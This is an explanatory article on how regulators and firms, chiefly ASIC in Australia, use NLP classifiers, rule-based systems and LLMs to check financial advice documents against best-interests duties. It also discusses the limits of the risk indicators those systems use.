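# Automated review of financial advice: how regulators and firms use AI to check compliance

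## What is a financial advice file review, and why automate it?

A financial adviser who tells a client to change retirement funds, buy insurance or borrow to invest usually has to put the recommendation and the reasons for it in writing. In a file review, a regulator or the adviser's firm examines that document and the records behind it to judge whether the advice met the adviser's legal duties. Reviews are slow because the reviewer has to read one document closely while checking it against several others. Most advice is never reviewed.

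Since 2018, regulators and firms have tried to use software for some of this reading. Regtech is technology that firms use to meet regulatory obligations, and suptech is technology that a regulator uses to supervise firms. A program that reads advice documents can be either, depending on who runs it. Such programs rely on natural language processing (NLP), which is the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. Many contain a classifier, a program that assigns an item, such as a sentence or a table, to one of several categories. For example, it might sort the sentences of an advice document into client goals, recommendations and everything else. Others use a large language model (LLM), which has been trained on very large amounts of text and can read a document and answer questions about it.

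Much of the public evidence comes from Australia, where the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates financial advice. Advisers there work under a licensee, the firm that holds the licence and must supervise them. Advisers record personal advice and the reasons for it in a Statement of Advice (SoA).

### One client's file

The SoA is only part of what a reviewer reads. *Assessing Regulatory Risk in Personal Financial Advice Documents* (Sherchan, Harris and colleagues, 2019) lists the other contents of a client file: a fact-find recording the client's circumstances, meeting notes, the adviser's research, disclosure statements for the recommended products, application forms and working papers. Only the SoA has to be in every file that contains personal advice. For a public trial of software, ASIC made up about 20 client files using just three kinds of document: meeting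 notes, a fact-find and an SoA (ASIC, *Regtech Financial Advice Files*, 2019).

ASIC's *Financial advice* (REP 562, 2018), a review of advice at five large institutions, describes a real case. The client was 58, single and without dependants, rented a home, had no debt, and earned about A$63,000 a year from part-time work. The client had about A$150,000 across two superannuation funds (Australian retirement savings) and hoped to retire at 65 on A$35,000 a year.

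At this stage, the reviewer checks whether the adviser gathered the relevant information about the client. ASIC published a checklist for this in *Financial advice* (REP 515, 2017). The client's objectives should be specific, measurable and ranked by priority, and the reasons for seeking advice should be in the client's own words. The file should cover income, debts, health, family, existing insurance and any changes the client can foresee. If something is missing or contradictory, the reviewer looks for signs that the adviser followed up with the client.

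The reviewer then checks the scope of the advice by comparing what the client asked for with what the adviser agreed to advise on. This client wanted to combine the two funds, have an investment risk assessment and look at life insurance, with A$75,000 of cover for death and permanent disability. An adviser may not narrow the scope so far that it excludes a critical issue.

The reviewer next checks the adviser's research, where the first problem in this case appears. A reviewer looks for a like-for-like comparison of the old and new products, including the option of keeping the old one and changing it. The client already had income protection insurance costing A$132 a year. Increasing that cover to the level the adviser thought right would have cost a projected A$2,658, but the adviser recommended a new policy at A$7,552.

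Last, the reviewer compares the SoA with everything that came before. The adviser recommended moving both funds into the licensee's own superannuation product and taking out new insurance, with first-year premiums of A$10,857, or about 7% of the client's retirement savings. The adviser admitted that the client was already well short of the retirement goal and that paying premiums out of superannuation would increase the shortfall. The SoA's justification was that protecting the client's family from debt was a higher priority, but the client had no family and no debt.

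That justification looks ordinary for an SoA when read on its own, so a reviewer catches the problem only by remembering the fact-find. The reviewer also has to ask who gained from the switch, and whether an adviser with no stake in the licensee's product would have recommended it.

### The duties behind the checks

These checks follow Australia's Corporations Act. Section 961B contains the best interests duty: the adviser must act in the client's best interests in relation to the advice. Because that is hard to prove in the abstract, the section also offers a "safe harbour", a list of steps that an adviser can take to show compliance. The adviser must

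- identify the client's objectives, financial situation and needs;
- identify the subject of the advice and the circumstances relevant to it;
- make reasonable inquiries where information is incomplete or inaccurate;
- have the expertise to advise on the subject, or decline;
- reasonably investigate products that might meet the client's needs, before recommending one;
- base all judgements on the client's relevant circumstances;
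- take any other step that would reasonably count as being in the client's best interests.

Section 961G also requires the advice itself to be appropriate, meaning it must be reasonable to conclude that the advice suits the client, assuming the adviser has met the best interests duty. Section 947D sets a narrower, more mechanical requirement for advice to replace one product with another. The SoA must give information about the costs of switching, any benefits the client may lose and any other significant consequences. Section 961J requires the adviser to put the client's interests ahead of the adviser's own and those of related parties.

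An adviser who breaches one of these duties tends to breach others. For example, an adviser who never looked into the client's existing fund cannot satisfy the safe harbour, and usually cannot show that leaving the fund was appropriate.

In the United Kingdom the closest equivalent is the suitability requirement of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. A firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation suits the client, and it normally explains why in a suitability report. Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In the United States the rules depend on the type of firm. Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest when they make a recommendation to a retail customer, while investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act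 of 1940. Neither American regime requires a document like the SoA for every recommendation, so a reviewer there may have no single document to start from.

In March 2025 the Australian Treasury published draft legislation to replace the SoA with a simpler "client advice record". It is unclear whether the change had taken effect by late 2026. ASIC's *Financial advice update* (September 2026) refers to misleading Statements of Advice, but in notices of bans for past conduct, which would read the same under the old rules or the new. The new document would still need checking, but it would look different from the ones developers used to build the existing tools.

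### How much advice gets checked

Sherchan and colleagues, who built a pilot system at IBM for the Australian regulator, estimate that a manual review takes 2 to 6 hours per document. At that rate, reviewing every SoA from an adviser who writes about one a week, or 50 a year, would take 100 to 300 hours a year. A licensee with 20 such advisers would need roughly one to four full-time reviewers.

Licensees don't do this. The usual figure is that 5% to 15% of SoAs are audited, but it is less reliable than it looks. Sherchan and colleagues attribute it to REP 515 and describe the audits as the government's, but ASIC's account of adviser audits in that report concerns the firms' own checks and doesn't include the percentage. ASIC reported that ten licensees, two from each of the five institutions, audited each adviser every 3 to 24 months, depending largely on past results, and typically looked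 at two to eight files each time. An adviser who wrote 50 SoAs a year and had one audit of five files would have 10% of them checked. The 5% to 15% range is therefore believable as a rough guide to large licensees around 2016, but it is not a measurement of the industry.

The audits that did take place were not very good. ASIC re-reviewed 160 files that the licensees' auditors had already checked. It found 29 files fully compliant, and the auditors had passed those too. In the other 131, the auditors never found everything that ASIC found. They noticed nothing wrong in 40 files, and in 72 they commented on some compliance issue without recording that the adviser had failed to comply. They recorded non-compliance in only 19. ASIC deliberately chose a mix of files with high and low audit ratings, so these proportions don't represent Australian advice in general.

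Lack of skill seems to be only part of the explanation. In routine audits, the auditors missed every problem in 37% of non-compliant files. When ASIC ordered the audit, and the auditors presumably knew that someone would check their work, the rate fell to 23%. ASIC suggested that resources and training also contributed. It also found that auditors sometimes told advisers to amend a deficient file to make it comply, in some cases as much as a year after the client received the advice.

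### Where the 75% comes from

The most striking figure in the case for automation, that 75% of reviewed files were non-compliant, comes from REP 562. Sherchan and colleagues wrongly present it as the failure rate among the 5% to 15% of documents that get an audit, but REP 562 was a separate exercise with its own sample.

For that review, ASIC selected the largest licensee in each of five institutions (AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank and Westpac). It obtained lists of new customers who had received advice in February 2015 about the institution's own main superannuation platform, then drew files at random until it had 40 usable ones per licensee, 200 in all. ASIC staff reviewed half the files and an independent company reviewed the rest using the same template, and 49 of the 200 passed.

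Sherchan and colleagues imply that the true rate of non-compliance could be even higher, because advisers often choose which files go to audit. These files were drawn at random, so that concern does not apply. However, every file involved an adviser recommending a product made by the adviser's own corporate group. The conflict of interest is sharpest in such cases, and ASIC's earlier review had already found more non-compliance in them. Seventy-five per cent is a fair estimate for that kind of advice at those firms in early 2015, but it is probably too high for Australian advice as a whole.

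ASIC classed a file as non-compliant when the adviser "had not demonstrated" compliance with the best interests duty and related obligations. Reviewers worked from the file, occasionally looking up a client's existing fund where the record seemed incomplete, and did not ask the adviser for an explanation. An adviser who had done the research but kept no record of it could fail alongside one who had done none. ASIC had good reason to be strict, since licensees must ensure that such records exist, but the 75% therefore includes files with inadequate records as well as those with inadequate advice.

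Visible harm to clients was much rarer. ASIC had significant concerns about the client's finances in 19 files, about 10% of the sample. In those cases the switch brought much higher fees or premiums without a matching benefit, or new insurance with exclusions or loadings after the adviser had apparently asked too little about the client's health. For the remaining 65% of files, ASIC judged that the damage was smaller, that there was no apparent effect, or that the file held too little information to tell. The adviser had not shown in any of these files that the client would be better off.

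### More recent reviews

In November 2025, ASIC released REP 824, a review of advice to set up a self-managed superannuation fund (SMSF), a private retirement fund run by its members. According to ASIC's *Financial advice update*, reviewers examined 100 client files from 27 advisers and 12 licensees. In 62 files the adviser failed to demonstrate compliance, and 27 of those raised significant concerns about harm to the client. The drop from 75% to 62% and the rise from 10% to 27% don't show whether advice has improved or worsened, because ASIC used risk indicators to pick files where it expected to find problems, and the serious concerns related to a small subset of the advisers.

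Some licensees "pre-vet" advice, meaning that someone checks it before it reaches the client. In REP 824, 33 of the 47 files with a record of pre-vetting (70%) failed ASIC's review, compared with 55% of the files with no such record. Licensees may well have sent their riskier cases for pre-vetting, so the comparison doesn't show that checking made the advice worse. But with so many pre-vetted files failing, a human check before delivery can clearly miss a lot of poor advice.

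ASIC wrote in its September 2026 update that it "continues to see poor quality personal advice" about superannuation contributions and rollovers, but it gave no new failure rate. In one case, a disciplinary panel reprimanded an adviser who had not checked whether a client had already started drawing a pension from superannuation.

### What software might add

A program that reads an SoA in minutes could read all of them before clients act on the advice. Manual reviews often come far too late for that. The clients in REP 562 received their advice in February 2015, and ASIC published its findings in January 2018. In its *Financial Advice Problem Statement* (2019), ASIC asked developers for programs that could extract the client's goals, the recommended products, asset values and the cost of advice from a file, then use them to build indicators of risk, though such programs would not necessarily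 leave clients better off.

Two measures help in judging such a program: precision, the share of flagged files that are truly deficient, and recall, the share of deficient files that are flagged. The human auditors in REP 515 recorded non-compliance in 19 files, all of which ASIC also found deficient. If ASIC's verdicts are taken as correct, the auditors' precision was 100%. But ASIC found 131 deficient files, so their recall was about 15%. Counting the 72 files on which the auditors only commented raises recall to 69%.

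Software can easily meet that standard, even without analysing the files. A program that flagged every file in the REP 562 sample as deficient would have had 100% recall and 75% precision. These figures mean little unless the developer reports both, along with how many of the files were deficient.

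## How is a legal duty turned into something a program can test?

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, defines a breach in advance. A standard requires a quality, such as careful driving, and someone must decide afterwards whether a particular person showed it. Rules are easier to apply, but they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. Standards fit individual cases better but take more work to apply and lead to more disagreement.

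The best interests duty is a standard. The safe harbour breaks it into steps, but the steps also contain standards, since the adviser's inquiries and product research must be "reasonable". Section 947D, on the costs of switching products, is closer to a rule, because a reader can check whether the Statement of Advice gives the required information.

A conventional program can only check the words and numbers in a document against rules that someone has already written. An LLM can take a looser instruction, such as "check whether this insurance is adequate", but someone still has to decide what counts as a right answer before anyone can test the model.

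### From the statute to six indicators

Sherchan and colleagues describe this translation in more detail than most. Their IBM team held workshops with ASIC's auditors and analysts and with Promontory, a compliance consultancy. Together they worked out how a breach of the Corporations Act's sections on personal advice might appear in an SoA. They identified 17 key risk indicators (KRIs), which are signs in a document that the advice may break a rule. Nine apply to any advice, and eight apply only to advice about SMSFs, where ASIC had found the most non-compliance.

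For example, the team turned the duty to investigate products reasonably into the question of whether an adviser who recommends switching funds researched the client's existing fund, compared it with the new one and justified any lost benefits. They then turned that question into checks on the text of the SoA. The program raises a warning if the SoA contains no statement showing that the adviser considered the existing fund, no comparison of costs and features, or nothing about the cost of switching or the benefits lost. Each step makes the question easier to answer but moves it further from the duty. The final test checks only whether the SoA mentions an investigation, not whether the investigation was reasonable.

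The team ranked the 17 by how strongly each seemed to signal non-compliance, looked at how they correlated, judged how easily software could extract each from an SoA, and kept six.

| Indicator | Question about the SoA | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-advice mapping | Does a recommendation address each of the client's goals? | A goal with no matching recommendation |
| Asset class diversification | Does the advice spread the money across two or more of ASIC's asset classes? | A single asset class |
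| Client's position after advice | Does the adviser consider the client's later position, with a ten-year projection? | No such discussion, or a worse position that the adviser doesn't acknowledge |
| Cash flow | Will the client's cash flow be positive after the advice? | No analysis, or an unexplained shortfall |
| Starting balance | How much money will the SMSF start with? | Less than about A$200,000, or no clear figure |
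| Insurance | How does the adviser deal with personal insurance? | No mention of it |

A bad result for the client doesn't always raise a warning. Some advisers wrote that cash flow would "improve by" a negative amount. The team rated this high risk because the advisers hadn't acknowledged that the client would be worse off. An adviser who wrote that cash flow would fall but that the client would still reach their investment goals got a low-risk rating.

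Eleven of the original 17 indicators were dropped. One covered borrowing above 60% of the value of the assets by clients who were over 55, in poor health or without a secure income. Others checked whether the client could service a new loan, whether the adviser had considered alternatives to an SMSF, and whether the scope of the advice covered what the client came for. Both indicators about switching products were also dropped, which left no test linked to section 947D, the most rule-like of the duties. None of the original 17 was linked to section 961J, on putting the client's interests first.

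ASIC's *SMSFs* (REP 575, 2018) gives an idea of how much these omissions matter. An independent expert reviewed 250 randomly selected files containing advice to set up an SMSF, and 228 (91%) failed. Advisers recommended a switch from an existing fund in 234 files, and in 204 of those they had not shown that they investigated the products adequately. In 214 of the 250 files, they appeared to have put their own interests, or a related party's, ahead of the client's. The six indicators test neither failing directly, although a fault found in nearly every file would not help much in deciding which file to read first.

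Some of the remaining indicators have the same weakness. Advisers in REP 575 recommended a single asset class, nearly always property, in 58 files. ASIC mentions three of these files that were compliant, each with a reasonable explanation on record. If there were no others, 95% of these files failed, barely more than the 91% for the whole sample.

In 2019, ASIC gave outside developers its own list of potential risks. The list restored several of the missing subjects, including switching information, scope and alternative strategies. It also added the failure to include warnings that legislation requires. That requirement is about as close to a pure rule as any in advice law.

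### Adequate insurance

The team first defined the insurance indicator as whether the adviser had considered adequate personal insurance for the client. They could not find a way to measure adequacy. It depends on the client's debts, dependants, health and existing cover, and reviewers can reasonably weigh these differently.

After going through sample SoAs with the auditors, the team changed the question to which of four things the adviser had done about insurance: recommended it, deferred it, excluded it from the scope of the advice ("scoped it out"), or left it out of the SoA. The program looks for sentences of the first three kinds and infers the fourth when it finds none. Leaving insurance out counts as high risk and deferring it as medium. The rating for scoping it out depends on the client's circumstances, so the auditor has to decide. Even with the categories fixed, the auditors disagreed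 about the ratings.

The new question can be answered, but the answer can give the wrong impression. The 58-year-old client in REP 562 was advised to buy expensive insurance to protect a family the client didn't have, yet that SoA would fall into the "recommended" category, apparently the safest of the four. Advice to keep existing cover is common but has no obvious category. In 79 of the 250 files in REP 575, the adviser left some money in the old fund mainly to preserve the client's insurance.

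Deferral is a sensible warning sign. ASIC criticised advisers who discussed insurance only after setting up the SMSF, because the prospect of losing cover might have changed the client's mind about setting up the fund. Scoping out is harder to rate, and firms disagree about it. ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (REP 824, 2025) examined the written policies of 12 licensees. Eight covered life insurance in SMSF advice: two prohibited advisers from scoping it out, three allowed it if the client didn't need the advice, and three did not specify either way.

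### The A$200,000 line

The starting balance should be easy to test because it is a number. Every SMSF, however small, has to pay for an annual audit, a tax return and a supervisory levy, so costs take a larger share of a small fund. Sherchan and colleagues treated a balance below about A$200,000 as a sign that an SMSF was probably a poor recommendation.

Reviewers broadly accepted that but disagreed about balances between A$200,000 and A$250,000, where their verdict could depend on their experience and the client's other details. SoAs also often contain several balances, for different funds or before and after fees. The auditors therefore asked for all the figures instead of a yes-or-no answer, and judged for themselves.

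They were probably right to. Of the 238 files in REP 575 with a usable balance, 77 were below A$200,000. Even if all 77 were non-compliant, that threshold would have caught only about a third of the 228 non-compliant files. The median balance in the non-compliant files was A$247,136, which is above the threshold. The band that reviewers disagreed about contained 19% of the files, more than any other band in ASIC's breakdown.

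The threshold works better as a guide to serious harm. ASIC thought that clients in 26 files risked being significantly worse off in retirement. In 14 of these, the fund started with A$200,000 or less and the oldest member was at least 55, with little time left to build it up. The other 12 involved heavy borrowing, which was among the indicators the team dropped. In both groups, ASIC considered the client's age together with the balance or debt, which a single threshold can't do.

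ASIC has changed its position several times. Its A$200,000 figure followed a 2013 report by the consultancy Rice Warner for the regulator, according to SMSF Adviser's *Fresh research challenges ASIC guidance on SMSF costs*. In July 2015, ASIC published guidance that an SMSF starting with that amount or less was, in many cases, "unlikely to be in the client's best interests", as Money Management's *ASIC scrutinise low balance SMSF advice* reported. ASIC presented such points as "compliance tips" about what it would examine more closely in its surveillance. By June 2018, in REP 575, it was describing exceptions above and below that figure. A small fund might suit a client who would do most of the administration or was about to add a large sum, and a large fund might not suit a client without the time or skill to run it.

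In October 2019, ASIC publicised a Productivity Commission finding that SMSFs with less than A$500,000 earned lower returns on average than industry and retail funds. The threshold in ASIC's guidance rose to A$500,000, according to ifa's *BT outlines top five takeouts from ASIC’s SMSF guidance*. Newer research by Rice Warner supported funds of A$200,000 or more. In December 2022, ASIC removed the minimum, saying that "balance alone is not the driving indicator of suitability".

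ASIC's *Example case studies* (2022) describes two invented couples with the same ages and finances but different answers on whether a self-managed superannuation fund (SMSF) may suit them. In both couples, the partners are 38 and 35 and earn A$125,000 each. Each couple has A$30,000 a year to spare and A$172,000 in superannuation. An SMSF may suit the first couple because they already invest in shares, enjoy it and plan to put their spare cash into superannuation. It may not suit the second couple, who have two small children, no interest in investing and a house deposit to save for. One partner may also need to keep existing insurance because of a health concern. ASIC also gives opposite answers for a second pair of cases with A$512,000 in superannuation.

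A program with a fixed threshold of A$200,000 would therefore have looked too lenient in 2019 and too rigid by the end of 2022. A low starting balance is still one of the risk indicators in REP 824, but ASIC says that no single indicator always identifies an unsuitable SMSF. The files that seriously concerned ASIC included funds that were not cost-effective, with starting balances from A$163,000 to A$1.53 million. ASIC's *Tips for giving self-managed superannuation fund advice*, last updated in February 2026, treats the balance as one factor among several and sets no minimum.

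Firms have kept their thresholds anyway. Seven of the 12 licensees in REP 824 had a minimum starting balance in policies covering 2023 and 2024, ranging from A$200,000 to A$500,000, and three made it mandatory. These minimums may be justified, since University of Adelaide research found that funds below A$200,000 were more likely to have lower net returns, as the trade magazine selfmanagedsuper reported when the guidance changed.

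New legislation can suddenly make an indicator outdated. Half the files in REP 575 involved a limited recourse borrowing arrangement, a loan that an SMSF uses to buy an asset, usually property. Tse (2026), in *LRBA ban needed comprehensive analysis, greater consultation*, reported in June on the effects of a ban on these loans, and Brownlee (2026), in *The SMSF borrowing change lands on the middle of your client book*, dates the change to 10 August. If the ban covers a loan, a test of whether the client borrowed too much is irrelevant. But advice given before the change must still meet the law that applied then, so a program would need both versions of the test and the date of the advice.

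### When the client asks for an SMSF

Reviewers in the IBM project also disagreed about clients who had said they wanted an SMSF. Some thought the request was reason enough to recommend one, whatever the client's circumstances, while others thought the circumstances should count for more. This affects a lot of advice, since in 58% of the files in REP 575 the client's main reason for seeing an adviser was to set up an SMSF.

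Whether to accept a client's request for an SMSF at face value has a fairly clear answer, unlike the argument over A$220,000 or A$240,000. In REP 575, published just before the project began, ASIC told advisers to "critically probe" why a client wants an SMSF. In REP 824, it warns them against being "order-takers" and cites a 2018 tribunal case in which an expert explained that an SMSF used to buy property is a possible way to meet a client's goal, not a goal in itself. The reviewers who accepted the request without question applied a weaker test than ASIC's.

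The goal-advice indicator could easily build in the same mistake. If an adviser records the client's goal as "set up an SMSF" and then recommends setting one up, the program will find a confident match and rate the order-taker's advice as low-risk. To prevent this, someone has to tell the program that some stated goals don't count as goals, which means deciding the question the reviewers disagreed on.

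Writing the test as code forces reviewers to settle on an answer that others can criticise. Without that, two reviewers with different views of the law can work side by side for years without anyone noticing. Overall verdicts may hide such differences. ASIC staff re-reviewed a fifth of the files in REP 575, about 50, and found only seven minor inconsistencies with the independent expert. But nine files in ten failed, often for several reasons at once, so reviewers could easily agree that a file failed without agreeing on why.

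### Are the indicators just proxies?

All of these tests replace a standard with something easier to measure. Legal scholars worried about this well before the Australian project. Kenneth Bamberger's article *Technologies of Compliance*, reviewed in Bradley's *Better (or Worse?) Risk Management Through Technology* (2009), examined the software that firms use to manage risk and comply with the law. Bamberger argued that programmers interpret legal requirements when they translate them into code, that the software's output hides the uncertainty in those judgements, and that people trust the output too much. If outsiders can't see how the software works, they can't easily correct a bad translation.

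Frank Pasquale (*George Washington Law Review*, 2019) accepts that automation can help where both the law and the facts are clear. But he argues that some decisions, including parts of corporate compliance, need reasons that a responsible person can put into words. A red light on a spreadsheet signals that something may be wrong without giving such a reason. In *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) warns that combining human and machine judgement in the courts could freeze the law in the form in which it was first coded. The history of the A$200,000 threshold suggests the same could happen in advice reviews, although the licensees that kept minimum balances show that a number can stay in use after the guidance has gone, even without software.

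Sherchan and colleagues reply that their system helps auditors and doesn't make the decision. The design partly supports this. ASIC's auditors helped to write the indicators, and the system gave them insurance categories and lists of balances rather than a verdict. It also lets a reviewer weight the indicators differently for different clients. In REP 824, ASIC likewise used indicators of adviser risk only to guide its choice of files, and the people who read those files passed more than a third of them.

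This is a good answer for the files that someone reads. But if the program rates a file as low risk and nobody opens it, the proxy alone has in effect determined the outcome. Most files would have gone unread without the software too, but a low-risk rating can make people more confident in a file that nobody has read. A reviewer can guard against this by also reading a random sample of the files rated low risk.

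It is harder to guard against when advisers use the same ratings before giving advice to clients, as the IBM team intended. Sherchan and colleagues write that continued use will "ensure that all personal financial advice is compliant before it is delivered". That goes well beyond directing a reviewer's attention. A green rating would have to mean that the advice complies, and the six indicators can't establish that because they don't test product switching or conflicts of interest.

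## How does a program read an advice document?

To check whether an SoA addresses each of the client's goals, a program must first find the goals and the recommendations in a document that may run to dozens of pages and follow any of several templates.

Most programs first extract the text and tables, then work out which heading each passage belongs under, find the passages relevant to the question, test them, and combine the results into an answer or a rating. They differ mainly in how they find and test the passages. IBM's 2018 pilot for ASIC used classifiers trained on labelled examples. SRAuditor, which a group led from Swinburne University of Technology published in 2022, used handwritten rules. LLMs have mostly replaced both approaches in new systems, but parts of the older designs remain.

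### Getting text out of the file

A Word file marks paragraphs and table cells, and usually headings too. A PDF mostly stores characters and their positions on the page, so a simple extraction program may read straight across a two-column table and join half of one sentence to half of another. Page footers can also end up in the middle of paragraphs in the extracted text. A scanned page is an image, so other software has to recognise the characters first.

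Every later step depends on handling these problems well. *Cognitive Compliance for Personal Financial Advice* (Chen, Sherchan and colleagues, 2019) lists the clean extraction of sentences, especially from PDFs, among the difficulties with a later version of the IBM system. That version was trained only on Word documents, but ASIC's test files included PDFs. Slides from another developer, Advice RegTech's *Financial Advice File Reviews* (2019), mention trouble with handwriting, images and the legends of pie charts. If the program loses the legend of a chart showing the client's investments, it can't match the percentages to the investments.

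The program also needs the headings, because the same words can mean different things under different headings. "Income protection, A$5,000 a month" is a fact about the client under "Your current position" and a recommendation under "Our advice". The developer behind Flexprod Industries' *Monitoring Financial Advice Files Regtech Initiative* began by pooling the words from all of a client's documents into one set, and later considered this a mistake. Pooling the words makes it impossible to tell whether the SoA contradicts the fact-find.

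Kang, Forkan and colleagues (2022), in *SRAuditor*, used text size to identify headings. Amazon's Textract service extracted each word from the PDF, along with its position and height. The program treated the tallest text as headings, the second tallest as subheadings and the rest as body text. It then attached each subheading to the nearest heading above it, and each paragraph and table to the subheading it fell under. The group found that this worked for Statements of Advice in general.

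Different templates put the same information in different places. The group used SoAs from two software packages, Midwinter and XPlan. Midwinter includes the client's goals in the executive summary, while XPlan gives them their own heading. Midwinter mostly uses paragraphs, while XPlan often uses tables with a title in the left column and the description in the right. The group therefore drew up a common outline with eight headings, such as "Personal Details", "Strategy" and "Disclosure", and mapped both templates onto it. This produces a structured record of the SoA. One entry in the group's example has the heading "Personal Insurance", the subheading "Existing cover", a sentence advising the client to cancel some policies, links to two tables, and the page numbers 27 and 28.

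### Classifiers that learn from labelled sentences

The IBM team used supervised learning to recognise goals instead of writing rules. In supervised learning, people label examples and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its labels mostly agree with theirs. *Evaluating goal-advice appropriateness for personal financial advice* (2019) describes the team's goal-matching method. Kang and colleagues report that compliance officers labelled 1,139 sentences as goals and 903 as advice in 194 SoAs, or only about ten sentences per document, and that the sentences were also sorted into 17 subjects such as insurance and superannuation.

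The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory. At each word it updates the memory roughly as follows:

new memory = (keep × old memory) + (add × new information)

"Keep" and "add" are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current word and what came before it. This lets a word near the start of a sentence affect how the network processes the end. "You asked us to review your insurance" and "We ask you to review your insurance" use nearly the same words, but the first states what the client wants and the second tells the client to do something. The LSTM labelled every sentence in the SoA as a goal, a recommendation or neither.

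A second model then matched goals to recommendations using textual entailment, which means judging whether one piece of text supports another. A client might want to "own the house outright before I retire", and the adviser might recommend "directing A$800 a month of surplus income to your loan". The two share no important words, so a keyword search would miss the connection. The model gave each match a confidence score. A goal with no matching recommendation counted as high risk, a low-confidence match as medium risk, and a high-confidence match as low risk.

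The medium rating may mean either that the advice only partly addresses the goal or that the adviser's unusual wording made the model's assessment uncertain. An auditor has to open the document to find out which.

Small error rates also matter, because an SoA has many sentences. The 202 training documents that Chen and colleagues used contained 66,340 sentences, or about 330 each. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1% of them as goals, a typical SoA would gain about three false goals. The adviser would have no recommendation for any of them, and the indicator would turn red. The team set a high confidence threshold to reduce such errors, but this also makes the program miss more genuine goals, and it can't flag an adviser for ignoring a goal it missed.

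The pilot used convolutional neural networks for insurance and the client's financial position. These pass a small window along the sentence and learn to detect short phrases, such as "recommend income protection", wherever they occur. In a later version, described in *Cognitive Compliance*, Sherchan, Chen and colleagues (2020) replaced these networks with a "bag of embeddings". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage. A bag of embeddings combines the lists for all the words in a sentence and ignores their order, so it is a poor way to tell who is recommending what to whom. But it is simpler than a convolutional network, and it may be enough when words like "trauma cover" identify the subject.

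After finding a statement about the client's position, a program still has to determine whether that position is good. The pilot used sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a passage sounds positive or negative, and separately extracted the numbers. It needed both because some advisers described a loss as an improvement. Advice RegTech concluded that sentiment analysis was not very valuable for judging advice, which is unsurprising because an adviser selling an unsuitable product will usually describe it favourably.

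### Sorting the tables

Much of the information a reviewer wants is in tables, which have few sentences to classify. Sherchan and colleagues sorted tables with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the training data and then vote. The trees used features of each table: how many dollar amounts it had, whether it contained a series of years, how many numbers were positive or negative, and which pairs of words occurred next to each other. Ten consecutive years above rows of dollar amounts suggest a projection, while "Australian shares" beside a percentage suggests a breakdown by asset class.

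When Chen and colleagues ran the classifier on 20 Statements of Advice from ASIC, it put 464 of the 489 tables under "other". It put 24 under asset class, one under cash flow and none under projections.

Once the program had classified a table, hand-written rules could check its contents. In the pilot, a rule checked whether an asset class table spread the money over more than one class. In the 2020 version, as Sherchan and colleagues describe it, an SoA only had to contain an asset class table, so a table showing 100% in property would apparently have passed. The test for the client's later position also became weaker. In the 2019 version it required only a statement that the adviser had considered the client's position, with no calculation. All 20 of ASIC's SoAs passed, even though the table classifier had found no projection in any of them.

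### From sentences to a traffic light

The program then combines its red, amber or green ratings for many separate sentences and tables into a rating for each indicator, and combines those into one for the whole SoA. The steps differ between versions of the IBM system. In 2019, for instance, the insurance indicator came from two yes-or-no tests. An SoA got a flag if it didn't recommend personal insurance, and another if it deferred or excluded the subject. Advice limited to investments would therefore get at least one flag, even if the client had never asked about insurance.

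Combining the indicators into an overall score is harder, because a total can hide a serious problem. Suppose green counts as 0, amber as 1 and red as 2. An SoA with five greens and one red scores only 2 out of a possible 12, even if the red means that the client will run out of cash. Sherchan and colleagues therefore allowed for indicators so important that a red on one of them makes the whole SoA red. An indicator's importance could also vary with the client's circumstances. The team didn't publish a fixed formula, and in 2019 it still listed the overall score among its difficulties.

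In the pilot, ASIC's auditors received the ratings in a spreadsheet they could sort and filter. IBM later built an application that showed each goal next to the recommendations the program had matched to it, alongside the original SoA. A reviewer could merge or delete goals, highlight one the program had missed, and explain the change in a comment. The system logged these corrections and used them for further training. This was probably the most useful part of the design, because the team had few labelled examples and its annotators had interpreted some of them differently.

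The shortage was worse for outsiders. The Flexprod prototype used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is common in one document and rare in the others, and then trained a random forest on the results. It had 24 SoAs to learn from, and only two were labelled as failures, too few for any method to learn what bad advice looks like.

### Rules that people write by hand

SRAuditor did not need training data. It used rules written in collaboration with Fourth Line, an Australian compliance company, for eight questions that an auditor might ask about an SoA. The questions were divided into easy, medium and hard.

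An easy question was whether the SoA advises on an SMSF. The program searched the section on the scope of the advice for "SMSF" or a listed synonym, such as "self managed super fund". If it found one, it checked that sentence and the ones immediately before and after for words showing whether the adviser was advising on the subject. The program highlighted the words that led to its answer, so anyone could follow the reasoning.

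The method works well when the answer depends on a few predictable words. Of the eight questions, it was least accurate on another supposedly easy one, whether the scope of advice shows that the adviser put the client's interests first. Kang and colleagues blame ambiguous keywords such as "cash" and "debt", which occur in discussions of both superannuation and managed funds. A better word list might have helped a little, but the question is a legal standard that no list of words will capture.

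Some rules also didn't test what their questions asked. One medium question asked whether the adviser recommended a strategy before recommending a product. The program searched the summary of advice for product names. If it found none or only one, the answer was "no". If it found several, it checked whether the word "new" went with a recommended product. As described, this tests whether the SoA names a new product. An adviser who recommended a strategy such as paying off a mortgage, but no product, would get a "no".

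The program used decision trees for the hard questions. One of these was whether the SoA shows that the recommended strategy is better than the alternatives. To answer this for insurance, the program first extracted the client's current and recommended policies, the premiums, the goals and the reasons given, and then went through seven steps.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
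| 1 | Does the client have existing insurance? | Step 2 | Answer "no" |
| 2 | Does the adviser consider it? | Step 3 | Step 6 |
| 3 | Is there evidence that the adviser recommended cheaper products? | Step 5 | Step 4 |
| 4 | Are there reasons for the recommended products? | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| 5 | Does the adviser compare the products in dollars? | Step 7 | Step 6 |
| 6 | Are there reasons for rejecting the current products? | Step 7 | Answer "no" |
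| 7 | Is there evidence that the advice meets the client's goals? | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |

Dana, an invented client, is 44 and wants to keep paying her mortgage if illness stops her working. The income protection she has through her superannuation fund costs A$640 a year and would pay her for up to two years. Her adviser recommends a new policy that costs A$1,480 a year and would pay her until she is 65. The statement of advice shows both premiums in a table and says that two years of payments may not be enough and that the new policy meets her goal.

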